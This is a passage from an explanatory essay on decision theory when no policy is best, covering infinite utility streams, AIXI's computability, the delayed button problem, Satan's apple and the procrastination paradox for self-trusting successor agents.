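Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, using a condition called **infinite Pareto**. Under this condition, stream x is at least as good as stream y if its reward is at least as high at every step, and strictly better if its reward is also higher at infinitely many steps. If a complete and transitive ranking of streams of 0s and 1s satisfies infinite Pareto and finite anonymity, then a non-Ramsey set exists. A non-Ramsey set is a collection N of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has one infinite subset in N and another outside it. Adrian Mathias showed that Solovay's model contains no such collection.

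To build N, take any infinite set S of steps and use them as switching times for two reward streams. Stream 1 gives a reward of 1 per step from the first switch to the second, stream 2 does so from the second to the third, and they keep alternating. S belongs to N if stream 2 is strictly better. For example, if S contains every step, the streams are 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, ….

We have to show that every S has a subset on the other side:

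- If stream 2 is better, remove the first switch. The streams then trade places, except that the old stream 1 loses its first few rewards. The new stream 1 is therefore better.
- If stream 1 is better, removing the first switch again makes them trade places. Removing enough of the later switches in pairs makes up for the lost rewards, because under finite anonymity it doesn't matter when the replacements arrive.
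- If they tie, remove the third and fourth switches, the seventh and eighth, and so on. Stream 2 then pays at infinitely many more steps, so it becomes better.

Lauwers also describes rankings based on free ultrafilters. A free ultrafilter classifies every set of steps as large or small. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large, and every set that leaves out only finitely many steps is large. Any set that contains a large set is large, and so is the overlap of two large sets. The agent prefers the stream whose running total is higher on a large set of steps. Of the two alternating streams, the one that starts with 1 ranks higher if the set of odd-numbered steps is large and ranks lower if the set of even-numbered steps is large. The axiom of choice guarantees that free ultrafilters exist but doesn't specify one.

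*Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2020) shows that these rankings need strictly more of the axiom of choice than non-measurable or non-Ramsey sets do, since such sets can exist even where the rankings don't. A ranking that satisfies strong Pareto also yields a set without the Baire property, a topological counterpart of measurability. *Paretian social welfare relations and Baire property* (2020) collects results of this kind. Each row of the table combines finite anonymity with one of the Pareto conditions.

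| Condition | Possible rewards | What a complete ranking entails |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | 0 and 1 | a non-measurable set (Zame) and a set without the Baire property (Dubey and Laguzzi) |
| Infinite Pareto | 0 and 1 | a non-Ramsey set (Lauwers) |
| Weak Pareto | all numbers from 0 to 1 | a non-measurable set (Zame) |
| Weak Pareto | all integers | a non-Ramsey set |
| Weak Pareto | 0 and 1 | nothing irregular |

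In the last row, weak Pareto requires only that the stream of all 1s rank above the stream of all 0s. We can satisfy this by ranking the stream of all 1s first and tying all the others.

### Explicit rankings and their cost

A more useful explicit ranking is sometimes possible. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, require reward stream x to rank above y if x gives at least as much reward at every step and more at all but finitely many. A real-valued function that meets this condition and finite anonymity exists exactly when the set of possible rewards contains no subset ordered like the integers. If there is such a subset, complete rankings that meet both conditions still exist, but none is constructive.

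The numbers from 0 to 1 contain such a subset, for example …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …, but the delayed button's payoffs (0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on) do not. For rewards like these, the ranking prefers the stream in which fewer steps give the lowest reward. If two streams tie, it compares how many steps give the second-lowest reward, and so on, stopping if both streams get some reward infinitely often.

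With the delayed button, every policy gets 0 at infinitely many steps, so all policies tie for best, including never pressing. The agent has a best policy only because this ranking ignores improvements at finitely many steps.

We can also keep strong Pareto if we rank fewer streams. In a finite environment without chance, a stationary deterministic policy always produces a stream that eventually repeats. We can compare two such streams by the difference between their discounted values as the discount factor approaches 1. This difference is a ratio of polynomials, so it has a limit, possibly infinite, and the sign of the limit determines which stream is better. The resulting ranking is explicit, complete and transitive on repeating streams, and it satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. The two alternating streams tie. The impossibility results therefore matter only if the agent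 has to rank a much larger set of streams.

### Choosing an action in uncountably many states

With finitely many actions, an agent can number the actions and, in every state, take the lowest-numbered one that is best. With infinitely many actions, there may be no such rule. If the agent also faces uncountably many states, picking a best action in each may require the axiom of choice, and the resulting policy can be as irregular as V. Kiefer and colleagues (2017) point out that probabilities in such a decision process are well defined only if the policy is measurable, and that a measurable policy may not exist without further conditions.

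Measurable selection theorems give conditions under which we can pick the actions measurably. Kazimierz Kuratowski and Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski proved one of the best known in 1965. It has three conditions:

- The actions form a complete separable metric space, such as the numbers from 0 to 1.
- In each state, the best actions form a non-empty closed set.
- For every open set of actions, the states that have a best action in it form a measurable set.

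The proof uses a countable list of actions instead of the axiom of choice. By separability, the list can be chosen to contain actions arbitrarily close to every action. In each state, the first pick is the first action on the list within 1/2 of a best action. The second pick is the first action on the list within 1/4 of a best action and within 1/2 of the first pick, and so on. The picks converge, and their limit is a best action because the set of best actions is closed. Each pick depends measurably on the state, so the limit does too.

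For a one-step problem, these conditions hold if the set of actions is compact and the reward is continuous in the action and measurable in the state. A discounted agent also needs transition probabilities that vary continuously with the action in a strong enough sense.

David Blackwell's 1968 example shows what can happen without such conditions. It uses Borel sets, which we can build from intervals or rectangles by taking complements and countable unions. A policy is Borel if, for any interval of actions, the states where the policy picks an action in that interval form a Borel set. Blackwell described a Borel set B in the unit square such that every x has some y with (x, y) in B, but no Borel function f has (x, f(x)) in B for every x.

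Suppose an agent sees x, chooses y, and gets a reward of 1 if (x, y) is in B and 0 otherwise. It could get 1 in every state, but every Borel policy gets 0 in at least one state. Changing the action in that state gives a better Borel policy. So if the agent compares policies state by state, no Borel policy is best, or even maximal. Randomising doesn't help, because every randomised Borel policy also has an expected reward of 0 in some state.

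One solution is to allow more policies. For any probability distribution over states, a universally measurable policy agrees with some Borel policy with probability 1, so its expected reward is still well defined. A theorem of Jankov and von Neumann implies that one of these policies gets a reward of 1 in every state. Another solution is to fix the distribution of x in advance. Some Borel policy then gets a reward of 1 with probability 1, so it is best when judged from the start, though it still fails in some states.

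Ornstein showed that when the goal is to reach a target and the state space is countable, one stationary policy is ε-optimal from every state. Kiefer and colleagues note that this result doesn't extend to uncountable state spaces.

### How far AIXI is from computable

None of these problems arises for AIXI, which has finitely many actions and countably many possible histories. We can define an optimal policy that chooses, after each history, the lowest-numbered action with the highest value. But no program computes an optimal policy for AIXI.

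In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that AIXI's policy is not computable. Suppose a program computes it. Then there is a computable environment that runs the same program, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program does, and gives a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. AIXI's mixture assigns this environment some weight w > 0. AIXI follows the program, so it gets 0 at every step and learns to expect 0 in future. But deviating would be worth at least w. Once AIXI's expected value falls below w, an optimal policy would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program is optimal.

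To measure how far a problem is from computable, Leike and Hutter use the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies questions by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in front of a check that a program can carry out:

- **Δ₁, or computable.** A program always halts with the right answer.
- **Σ₁.** The question has the form "is there a k such that …?" An example is whether a program ever halts. A program can confirm a yes but not always a no.
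- **Δ₂, or limit computable.** A program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, but we may never know that it has settled. For a real number, the estimates converge to it. A program with an oracle for the halting problem could answer these questions outright.
- **Π₂.** The question has the form "for every m, is there a k such that …?" An example is whether a program halts on every input.
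- **Δ₃ and Δ₄.** A program could answer these questions with stronger oracles. For Δ₃, the oracle solves the halting problem for programs that already have a halting oracle. For Δ₄, it is one level stronger again.

The table gives upper bounds for agents with an infinite horizon and discounted rewards. The first row assumes a computable discount function and an environment that never stops producing percepts.

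| Agent | Some optimal policy | Some ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment | Δ₂ | computable |
| AIXI, counting only histories that never end | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI, counting all rewards received | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |

The difference between the last two columns comes from ties. A program can estimate the values of two actions more and more precisely, but it can never confirm from these estimates that the values are exactly equal. An ε-optimal agent can stop once its estimates are precise enough. The guessing problem has the same structure. We can find the best guess in the limit by starting with 0 and changing to 1 if the program halts with output 1. If it never halts, we may never learn that 0 was a safe answer.

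The difference between the last two rows comes from environments that may end. AIXI's mixture includes programs that stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can filter them all out. The original definition of AIXI's value counts only rewards in histories that go on forever. Deciding whether a program produces a percept at every step is a Π₂ problem.

That definition can also lead to bad choices. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives 0.01 and then 0 forever. An agent that counts only endless histories chooses the smaller reward.

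Leike and Hutter's alternative counts every reward the agent receives before the environment ends. If rewards are non-negative, the total never decreases as a program computes further ahead, so the value is limit-computable. AIXI then has a limit-computable ε-optimal policy.

They consider limit computability the minimum for a useful ideal, because it allows an "anytime" algorithm that we can stop at any point for a provisional answer. This guarantee is weak because we have no general way to tell how good the provisional answer is. We can't always get a stronger one, because for some choices of AIXI's universal machine and of ε, every ε-optimal policy under the alternative definition would let us solve the halting problem. Under the original definition, every such policy would let us answer every Π₂ question, so none is even limit computable.

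### Approximating values from below

Wyeth and Hutter obtain a stronger result for values. When an environment in the mixture stops producing percepts, they treat this as ignorance about what comes next rather than as the agent's death. The agent assumes the worst continuation, and the Choquet integral, introduced for this kind of uncertainty, gives the expected utility.

Suppose the utility is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable, which means that a program can produce rising estimates that converge to it. If a program can also approximate the environment's probabilities from below, then the best achievable value is lower semicomputable too. Each estimate of that value is then a lower bound, which limit computability alone does not ensure, because it allows estimates to move up and down as they converge.

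But the true value could still be much higher than the current estimate. To choose between two actions, an agent also needs upper bounds, so it can tell that the action it rejects is not much better than the one it picks. Wyeth and Hutter therefore say that their result doesn't directly improve the one for ε-optimal policies. Their result can also fail if rewards can be negative and the agent treats the end of an environment as death.

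The best policy can depend on whether the agent assumes death or ignorance. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the environment ends with probability 1/2 before the agent receives the reward. The reward at step t has weight 1/2^t, and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2.

| Policy | Value if ending means death | Value under the worst continuation |
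|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If ending means death, the agent gets no further reward. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, because 1 is the lowest possible reward, so the risky policy becomes better. If 0 were a possible reward, the worst continuation would give 0 forever, and the two columns would be the same.

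### Questions to ask of an existence proof

Proofs that an optimal policy exists differ in how much of the axiom of choice they use. The compactness proof for finitely many actions and numerical values needs none, because at each history we can take the lowest-numbered action that leaves the supremum of achievable values unchanged. Proofs that build a sequence of better and better policies usually need dependent choice. If a proof uses the full axiom of choice, we should look for a rule that could replace it, like the list in the selection theorem. Without such a rule, the policy may have no explicit definition.

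We can evaluate a policy only if its expected reward is well defined, so with uncountably many states we have to check that the policy is measurable. If the proof covers only Borel policies, we should also check whether it guarantees a best action in every state or only with probability 1.

A program can plan far enough ahead to guarantee a policy whose value is within any chosen ε of optimal if the agent knows its environment, the environment is computable and never ends, and rewards are bounded and computably discounted. For AIXI, a program can at best produce a sequence of policies that eventually becomes ε-optimal, with no general way to tell when it has.

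## Choosing when no policy is best

An agent without a best policy still has to act, and it can do very badly by looking for improvements one step at a time. Suppose the agent in the delayed button problem waits whenever pressing one step later would give more than pressing now. At step 2 it compares 0.5 with 0.67, and at step 100 it compares 0.99 with about 0.9901. The later press always gives more, so the agent never presses and gets 0, the lowest possible payoff.

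Each comparison is correct. The better plan is to wait and then press, but the agent carries out only the first half before switching to a new plan. To avoid this, it must choose a policy that presses at a definite step and follow that policy when the step arrives.

### Pressing late enough

The agent can settle for an ε-optimal policy, which here means pressing the button at any step t that is at least 1/ε. For ε = 0.05 the agent can press at step 20 or later, and for ε = 0.001 at step 1,000 or later. However, the agent's preference doesn't determine ε. A smaller ε always allows a better policy, so there is no best ε, just as there is no best step in the delayed button problem.

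The agent also has to apply the margin to a whole policy. Suppose instead that at each step it may take any action that is part of some policy within 0.05 of the supremum. At step 20 it may press, but it may also wait, because pressing at step 21 is within the margin too. The same is true at every later step, so the agent can follow this rule forever without pressing.

An agent can avoid that problem by setting a satisfactory threshold and pressing at the first step that reaches it. With a threshold of 0.95, it presses at step 20. The threshold has to be attainable, because an agent with a threshold of 1 waits forever. It also shouldn't be too low, because an agent with a threshold of 0.5 presses at step 2 and gives up almost half of what it could get.

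With a deadline at step 1,000, the best policy is to press at step 1,000 for a payoff of 0.999. If the deadline is real, for example because a battery runs out, the agent has nothing more to decide. If a designer picks the deadline, it is as arbitrary as the choice of ε, since moving it to step 2,000 would raise the payoff to 0.9995. The deadline must also stay fixed, because an agent that always plans for the next 1,000 steps postpones the press forever.

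Discounting also gives the agent a definite time to press, but it makes an agent that doesn't mind waiting accept a smaller reward than it could get by waiting longer.

A real penalty for waiting is less arbitrary. Suppose each step of waiting carries a penalty of 0.0001. Waiting from step t to step t + 1 raises the payoff by 1/(t(t + 1)), which exceeds the penalty as long as t(t + 1) is less than 10,000. This holds at step 99 but not at step 100, so the agent should press at step 100. It gets 0.99 minus 0.0099 for the 99 steps of waiting, or about 0.98. If waiting has no penalty, though, adding one replaces the agent's problem with a different one.

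Most of these remedies require some commitment. An agent that plans to press the button at step 100 will find then that pressing at step 101 would give slightly more, so if it reconsiders, it will wait. It could instead set a timer that presses the button at step 100 even if the agent would then rather wait. This guarantees 0.99, but the agent can no longer respond to new information, and it still has to choose when the timer goes off.

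Randomising doesn't remove the need to choose, either, because the expected payoff always stays below 1. Choosing one of the first 100 steps at random gives about 0.948, slightly less than pressing at step 20 for certain. If the agent presses with probability 1% at each step, it gets about 0.953, and with probability 0.1% about 0.993. Lowering the probability always raises the expected payoff unless it reaches 0, when the agent never presses, so the agent still has to choose a probability even though none is best.

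### Naming a number

These remedies work well because the supremum is finite. In *The Number Choosing Game*, a 2016 post on the forum LessWrong, an agent names any finite number and receives that much utility. There is no finite supremum, so every choice falls short of other choices by arbitrarily large amounts. For example, naming a billion yields a billion less utility than naming two billion.

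Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, adopts a rule that covers both problems. The agent should choose an act that maximises expected utility if there is one. Otherwise, for some large n, it may choose any act whose expected utility is within 1/10ⁿ of the least upper bound, or at least 10ⁿ if there is no upper bound. With n = 6, the agent may press the delayed button at step 1,000,000 or later, and it may name any number from a million upwards. It then loses at most a millionth with the button, but there is no limit on how much it gives up in the naming game.

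In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) discuss a person whom God lets live for any finite time she chooses. If the value of a longer life has an upper bound, they think "pick a large number" is useful advice. If the value grows in proportion to the length of life, they offer only a ranking, in which asking for two years is more rational than asking for one, and asking for three is more rational still.

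In the naming game, randomising can give an infinite expected payoff. The agent can use the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins 2 if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains, the expected value is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

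which is infinite. An agent that names whatever number the game produces therefore has a higher expected payoff than an agent that names any fixed number. But the number it names is always finite and usually small. It exceeds 1,000 only if the first nine tosses all land tails, which has a probability of 1/512. An agent that simply names 1,000 does better more than 99% of the time.

This lottery isn't a best policy, because the agent could add 1 to the number the game produces. An agent that compares policies only by expected value would miss the improvement, since both expected values are infinite.

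Russell and Isaacs (2020) show in *Infinite Prospects* why it is hard to put a value on the lottery. Suppose an agent values money in proportion to its amount. If the lottery stops after at most n tosses, with no prize unless one of them lands heads, it is worth exactly n. The full lottery is better than each of these shorter versions, so it is worth more than any finite sum. But it always pays a finite sum, so anything worth more than every finite sum is worth more than the lottery. So no certain outcome is exactly as good as the lottery.

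Once the agent sees the lottery's result, it will want to start again, whatever the result is. Suppose the first heads comes on the fourth toss, so the agent is about to name 16. A fresh lottery is worth more than 16, so the agent would rather start again. If it can always do so, it never names a number. The lottery therefore helps only if the agent commits to the first result.

Russell and Isaacs argue that such preferences are defective because they violate the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies when the possibilities are divided into countably many cases, each with positive probability. If an agent considers A at least as good as B in every case, and strictly better in some, it should strictly prefer A overall. With two independent St Petersburg lotteries, the agent prefers the second given any result of the first, and vice versa. The principle then requires it to strictly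 prefer each lottery to the other, which is impossible. Expected-utility agents with bounded payoffs, as in the delayed button problem, satisfy the principle.

*The Number Choosing Game* also describes a game in which a player starts with 100 units and can toss a fair coin as many times as she likes. Heads triples her total, and tails reduces it to zero. Each planned toss multiplies her expected total by 1.5, so it grows without limit as she plans more tosses. A plan to toss ten times has an expected total of about 5,767, but she keeps anything only if all ten tosses land heads, which has a probability of 1/1,024. If she never stops, she loses everything with probability 1.

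### Can any choice be rational?

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock described a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, and asked when we should drink it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* quotes the passage. Whenever we drink the wine, it would have been better later, but if we never drink it, we get no wine.

*The Number Choosing Game* concludes that perfect rationality is impossible in such cases. It defines a perfectly rational agent as one that maximises utility. An agent that names x + 1 is more rational than an otherwise identical agent that names x, so for every agent there is a more rational one. The argument also works when utility is bounded. If agents may name any number below 100, then 99.9 is better than 99, and 99.99 is better still. The post assumes that naming a longer number doesn't use up time or effort that the agent values. If it did, there could be a best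 number to name.

Several commenters objected. One argued that the definition begs the question, because nothing can maximise utility where there is no maximum. Another compared the game to a linear programming problem with no upper limit, where a solver that reports "unbounded" has given the right answer and isn't considered defective.

The post's author replied that recognising the problem as unsolvable doesn't settle what to do. The agent still has to name a number, and it could always have named a higher one just as easily. This answers the linear programming comparison well, but it doesn't justify the definition. Everyone agrees that no agent can maximise utility here, though they disagree about whether rationality requires maximising when that is impossible.

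On Meacham's rule, a good enough choice is rational even when no policy is best. Russell and Isaacs similarly say that when every strategy is worse than some other, choosing one of them doesn't seem especially blameworthy. The best argument for this view is that an agent can't have a duty to do what no agent could do.

The main objection is that "good enough" has no principled boundary. Naming 2 seems foolish when the agent could name a million, but naming a million seems just as foolish when it could name a billion. With the delayed button, a defender can reply that the boundary hardly matters, because an agent that presses at step 1,000,000 can gain at most a millionth by waiting longer. In the naming game, the defender can only reply that an agent has to stop somewhere and that any large number is far better than none.

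Arntzenius and colleagues compare picking a number to the predicament of Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and will go to one of them rather than starve. The comparison explains how an agent can pick without a decisive reason, but it doesn't fully justify the pick, because the bales are equally good, while every number is worse than the one after it.

Another view is that these cases are dilemmas, in which every option is wrong because a better one is available. This keeps the plausible rule that we shouldn't knowingly choose a worse option when a better one requires no greater sacrifice. But if every choice is wrong, the agent has no reason under this rule to name a billion rather than 1. A defender can reply that some choices are more wrong than others, and rank them as Arntzenius and colleagues do. The dilemma view then leads to much the same choices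 as the good-enough view. The two views still differ on whether an agent that names a billion has done anything wrong.

### Satan's apple

An agent can sometimes avoid endless delay by predicting its own behaviour. If the agent with the delayed button knows at step 2 that it will never press later, it should press now. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a similar case in which Donald Trump is in Purgatory, and each day God offers him two extra days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. If he accepts ten offers and then stops, he spends 10 days in Hell and 20 in Heaven, but if he accepts every offer, he never leaves Hell. He makes the mistake of judging each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

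In their next puzzle, Satan's apple, correct predictions don't help. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden, though she still gets to eat them. In Meacham's version, the pieces are 1/2 of the apple, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the utility of each piece is its size, and expulsion lowers Eve's utility by 10.

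| Pieces Eve takes | none | first | first two | first ten | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.999 | −9 |

The first piece adds 0.5 to Eve's utility whatever else she takes. She is expelled only if she takes infinitely many pieces, and taking or refusing a single piece can't change whether the total is finite or infinite. The same argument applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused them all.

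Suppose first that Eve must choose all her pieces at once. No choice is best, because she can always add another piece to any finite set. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she isn't required to take a piece just because taking it is better whatever else she does.

That inference is valid when there are finitely many options. Suppose you are choosing an outfit, and your green trousers would improve any outfit without them. Since there are finitely many outfits, there is a best one, and it must include the trousers, so you should wear them. Any best set of apple pieces would also have to include the first piece, but there is no best set, so it doesn't follow that you should take that piece.

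Now suppose Satan offers the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. If Eve can bind herself, she can commit to taking only the first million pieces. If she can't, whether she should take a piece depends on how that choice affects her later ones. If taking the first piece would lead her to take all the others, and refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it.

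But if her present choice has no influence on later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she should take every piece, even though she knows that God will expel her. They compare her to an infinite group of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect the others' decisions, so he does best for Eve by recommending that she take piece 37, and the others reason the same way. On this view, Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, and she has done nothing irrational.

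Eve's commitment also has to be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the observation that even tiny independent chances of breaking the commitment make it fail. If Eve has a one in ten million chance of accepting each later piece, she will accept infinitely many with probability 1. Her commitment would work if these chances shrank quickly enough. For example, if her chance of lapsing at the nth later piece were 1/2ⁿ, the expected number of lapses would be 1, and with probability 1 she would lapse only finitely many times.

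Choosing one step at a time can fail even when a best policy exists. In another example from Arntzenius and colleagues, Fred says "0" or "1" at every step and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. Always saying "1" is a best policy. But no single answer affects whether he wins, so if he can't influence his later answers, he is indifferent at every step and may say "0" forever. They think Fred should form an intention at the start to say "1" every time, if he can.

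### Should a decision theory depend on binding?

Meacham objects to blaming Eve's misfortune on her inability to bind herself. He attributes to Arntzenius and colleagues a "Binding Principle", under which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

He objects that letting Eve bind herself changes the problem by giving her extra options. Her success with them doesn't show that the theory gives good advice without them. Omniscience would also help an agent, but we wouldn't ignore a theory's bad advice to everyone who isn't omniscient.

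Meacham argues that some decision theories can help an agent that can't bind itself. If he is right, the principle is less plausible. Under his "cohesive decision theory", an agent should follow the complete strategy that is best according to its initial beliefs and utilities. Eve would then act as she would have wanted to bind herself to act, even if she had no way to bind herself.

Eve has no best strategy, so she has to settle for a good enough one. Meacham notes that his theory permits her to stop taking pieces but doesn't require it. As with the delayed button, she could take every piece, and each choice would still fit some good enough strategy. Taking piece 500 fits the strategy of taking only the first 500 pieces, and taking piece 501 fits the strategy of taking only the first 501. According to Meacham, the theories of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen can require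 her to stop if she has already planned to.

Russell and Isaacs are unconvinced by resolute choice, which means choosing a strategy at the outset and following it even when it starts to look bad. They consider it a way of giving up, because decision theory would then guide only one special decision. They also point out that the excuse for the agent who can't control her later choices doesn't depend on infinity. If it is a good excuse, it also applies to agents whose finite series of choices leaves them worse off.

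Their criticism has some merit, but for the delayed button the alternative is worse. An agent that reconsiders at every step and always acts on the latest comparison gets 0. If it follows a fixed plan, it can get 0.99, though it must refuse one tiny improvement.

### Discontinuity at infinity

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, identify a common structure in these problems, which they call discontinuity at infinity. A series of choices, each apparently reasonable, converges to a limit whose utility is much lower than the limit of the choices' utilities. In Satan's apple, the strategy of taking the first n pieces converges to taking every piece as n grows. Its utility approaches 1, but taking every piece has a utility of −9. In the terms we used for compactness, the value function is not upper semicontinuous.

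Bartha and colleagues argue that this makes Eve resemble someone with cyclic preferences, because both are vulnerable to money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that together leave her worse off. The stamp collector, for example, will pay a little for each swap and soon have her original stamp back and less money.

We can build a similar pump for Eve. Satan charges her half the utility of each piece, so every piece is still worth taking. Once she has taken them all, she has paid 0.5 and faces expulsion. He then offers to cancel all her choices for a fee of 8, and she accepts because cancelling them raises her utility from −9 to 0. She now has no apple and has paid 8.5, and Satan can start again.

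Philosophers use money pumps to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational, but Eve's preferences are transitive and have no obvious defect. She just wants to stay in Eden and eat more apple. Bartha and colleagues consider whether binding herself could protect her, or whether a theory of deliberation in which her beliefs about her own choices change could help. They conclude that, if these solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid. One possible response is to rely only on pumps that need finitely many trades, which would keep the stamp collector's three-trade pump but exclude Eve's, which needs infinitely many.

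### The procrastination paradox

An agent may also put off pressing a button forever when waiting brings no improvement. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the procrastination paradox, in which an agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. At each step, the agent can press it or leave the task to its successor, which may be the same program one step later. We can set the payoff at 1 if anyone ever presses the button and 0 otherwise.

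Suppose each agent presses the button unless it can prove that waiting is at least as good. The first agent reasons that its successor will either press or prove that someone will press later. Because it trusts its successor's proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, so it waits. Every later agent reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

Unlike the delayed button, this problem has a best policy, since pressing at any step gives the full payoff of 1. There are only two possible payoffs, so no infinite sequence of policies can keep improving.

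| | Delayed button | Procrastination paradox |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for pressing at step t | 1 − 1/t | 1 |
| Endless improvement? | yes | no |
| Best policy? | none | press at any step |
| Why the agent waits | a later press pays more | it trusts a successor to press |
| Is that reason correct? | yes | no |

The mistake is in the chain of trust. The first agent's belief that someone will press depends on the second agent's, which depends on the third's, and so on without end. The chain is like a proof by induction with no base case, because no agent ever presses.

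In formal logic, the flaw is assuming that an agent can fully trust a successor that uses the same proof system. Such trust would require the system to prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system can prove it. For the false statement 0 = 1, this amounts to proving the system's own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so it can prove anything.

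If the agents instead use the standard axioms of set theory, without any assumption of trust, they can't make the argument for waiting, so the first agent presses. But they also can't approve harmless changes to themselves if that requires trusting a successor with the same proof system. This limitation is called the Löbian obstacle, after Löb's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares warn that any solution to the obstacle must avoid bringing back the paradox. They note that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead of proofs, is subject to almost the same paradox.

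### Putting the successors in order

One fix is to give the agents a well-founded order of successors, which means that no series of handovers can go on forever. Some agent then has no successor to rely on and must press.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a way to do this with a series of proof systems. T₀ is standard set theory, and each later system adds the assumption that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅, and so on down to T₀. If every agent waits when it can, the eighth agent uses T₀ and presses because it can't justify waiting. But the first agent can justify only seven handovers, so an agent that needs to modify itself indefinitely will eventually run out of them.

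This completely solves the procrastination paradox, because pressing at step 8 gives the same payoff as pressing at step 1. With the delayed button, the same arrangement gives 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Starting with T₉₉ would give 0.99, and starting with a higher index would always give more. A well-founded order of successors guarantees that some agent presses the button, but there is still no best policy when later presses give higher payoffs.

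There is also a way to allow endless handovers. Fallenstein and Soares cite a result that there are infinitely many sound proof systems, each of which can trust the next about a limited class of statements, those of the form "for every n, this holds", where a program can check each case. For example, the statement could be that, for every n, the AI does not destroy the world in the first n steps. The claim that someone will eventually press the button doesn't have this form, because it requires a press at some step but sets no limit on how late that step can be.

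Discounting makes more of an agent's goals fit this form. To compare a new action with a default action, the agent totals each one's discounted rewards over finitely many steps, then adds to the new action's total the most it could still earn later. The new action is at least as good exactly when this adjusted total is never lower than the default's, however many steps the agent counts for each. A program can check each comparison if the rewards and weights are suitably computable. Discounting also removes the reason to delay, because with a factor of 0.9, pressing one step later is worth only 0.9 times as much as pressing now.

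More recent work uses expected utility instead of proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts a successor if it wouldn't prefer to modify that successor. They study updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy with the highest expected utility. If utility depends only on how the agent behaves, not on how it reasons, the agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, because some policy without self-modification produces the same behaviour.

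In another version, the agent chooses one action at a time. Demski and colleagues must then assume that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good. Satan's apple violates this assumption if Eve treats her choices as independent. Refusing every piece is better overall than taking every piece, but refusing any single piece looks worse than taking it.

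Choosing a complete policy avoids that conflict, but only if some policy has the highest expected utility. No policy does in Satan's apple or the delayed button problem, so the agent still needs a rule for choosing a policy that is good enough.
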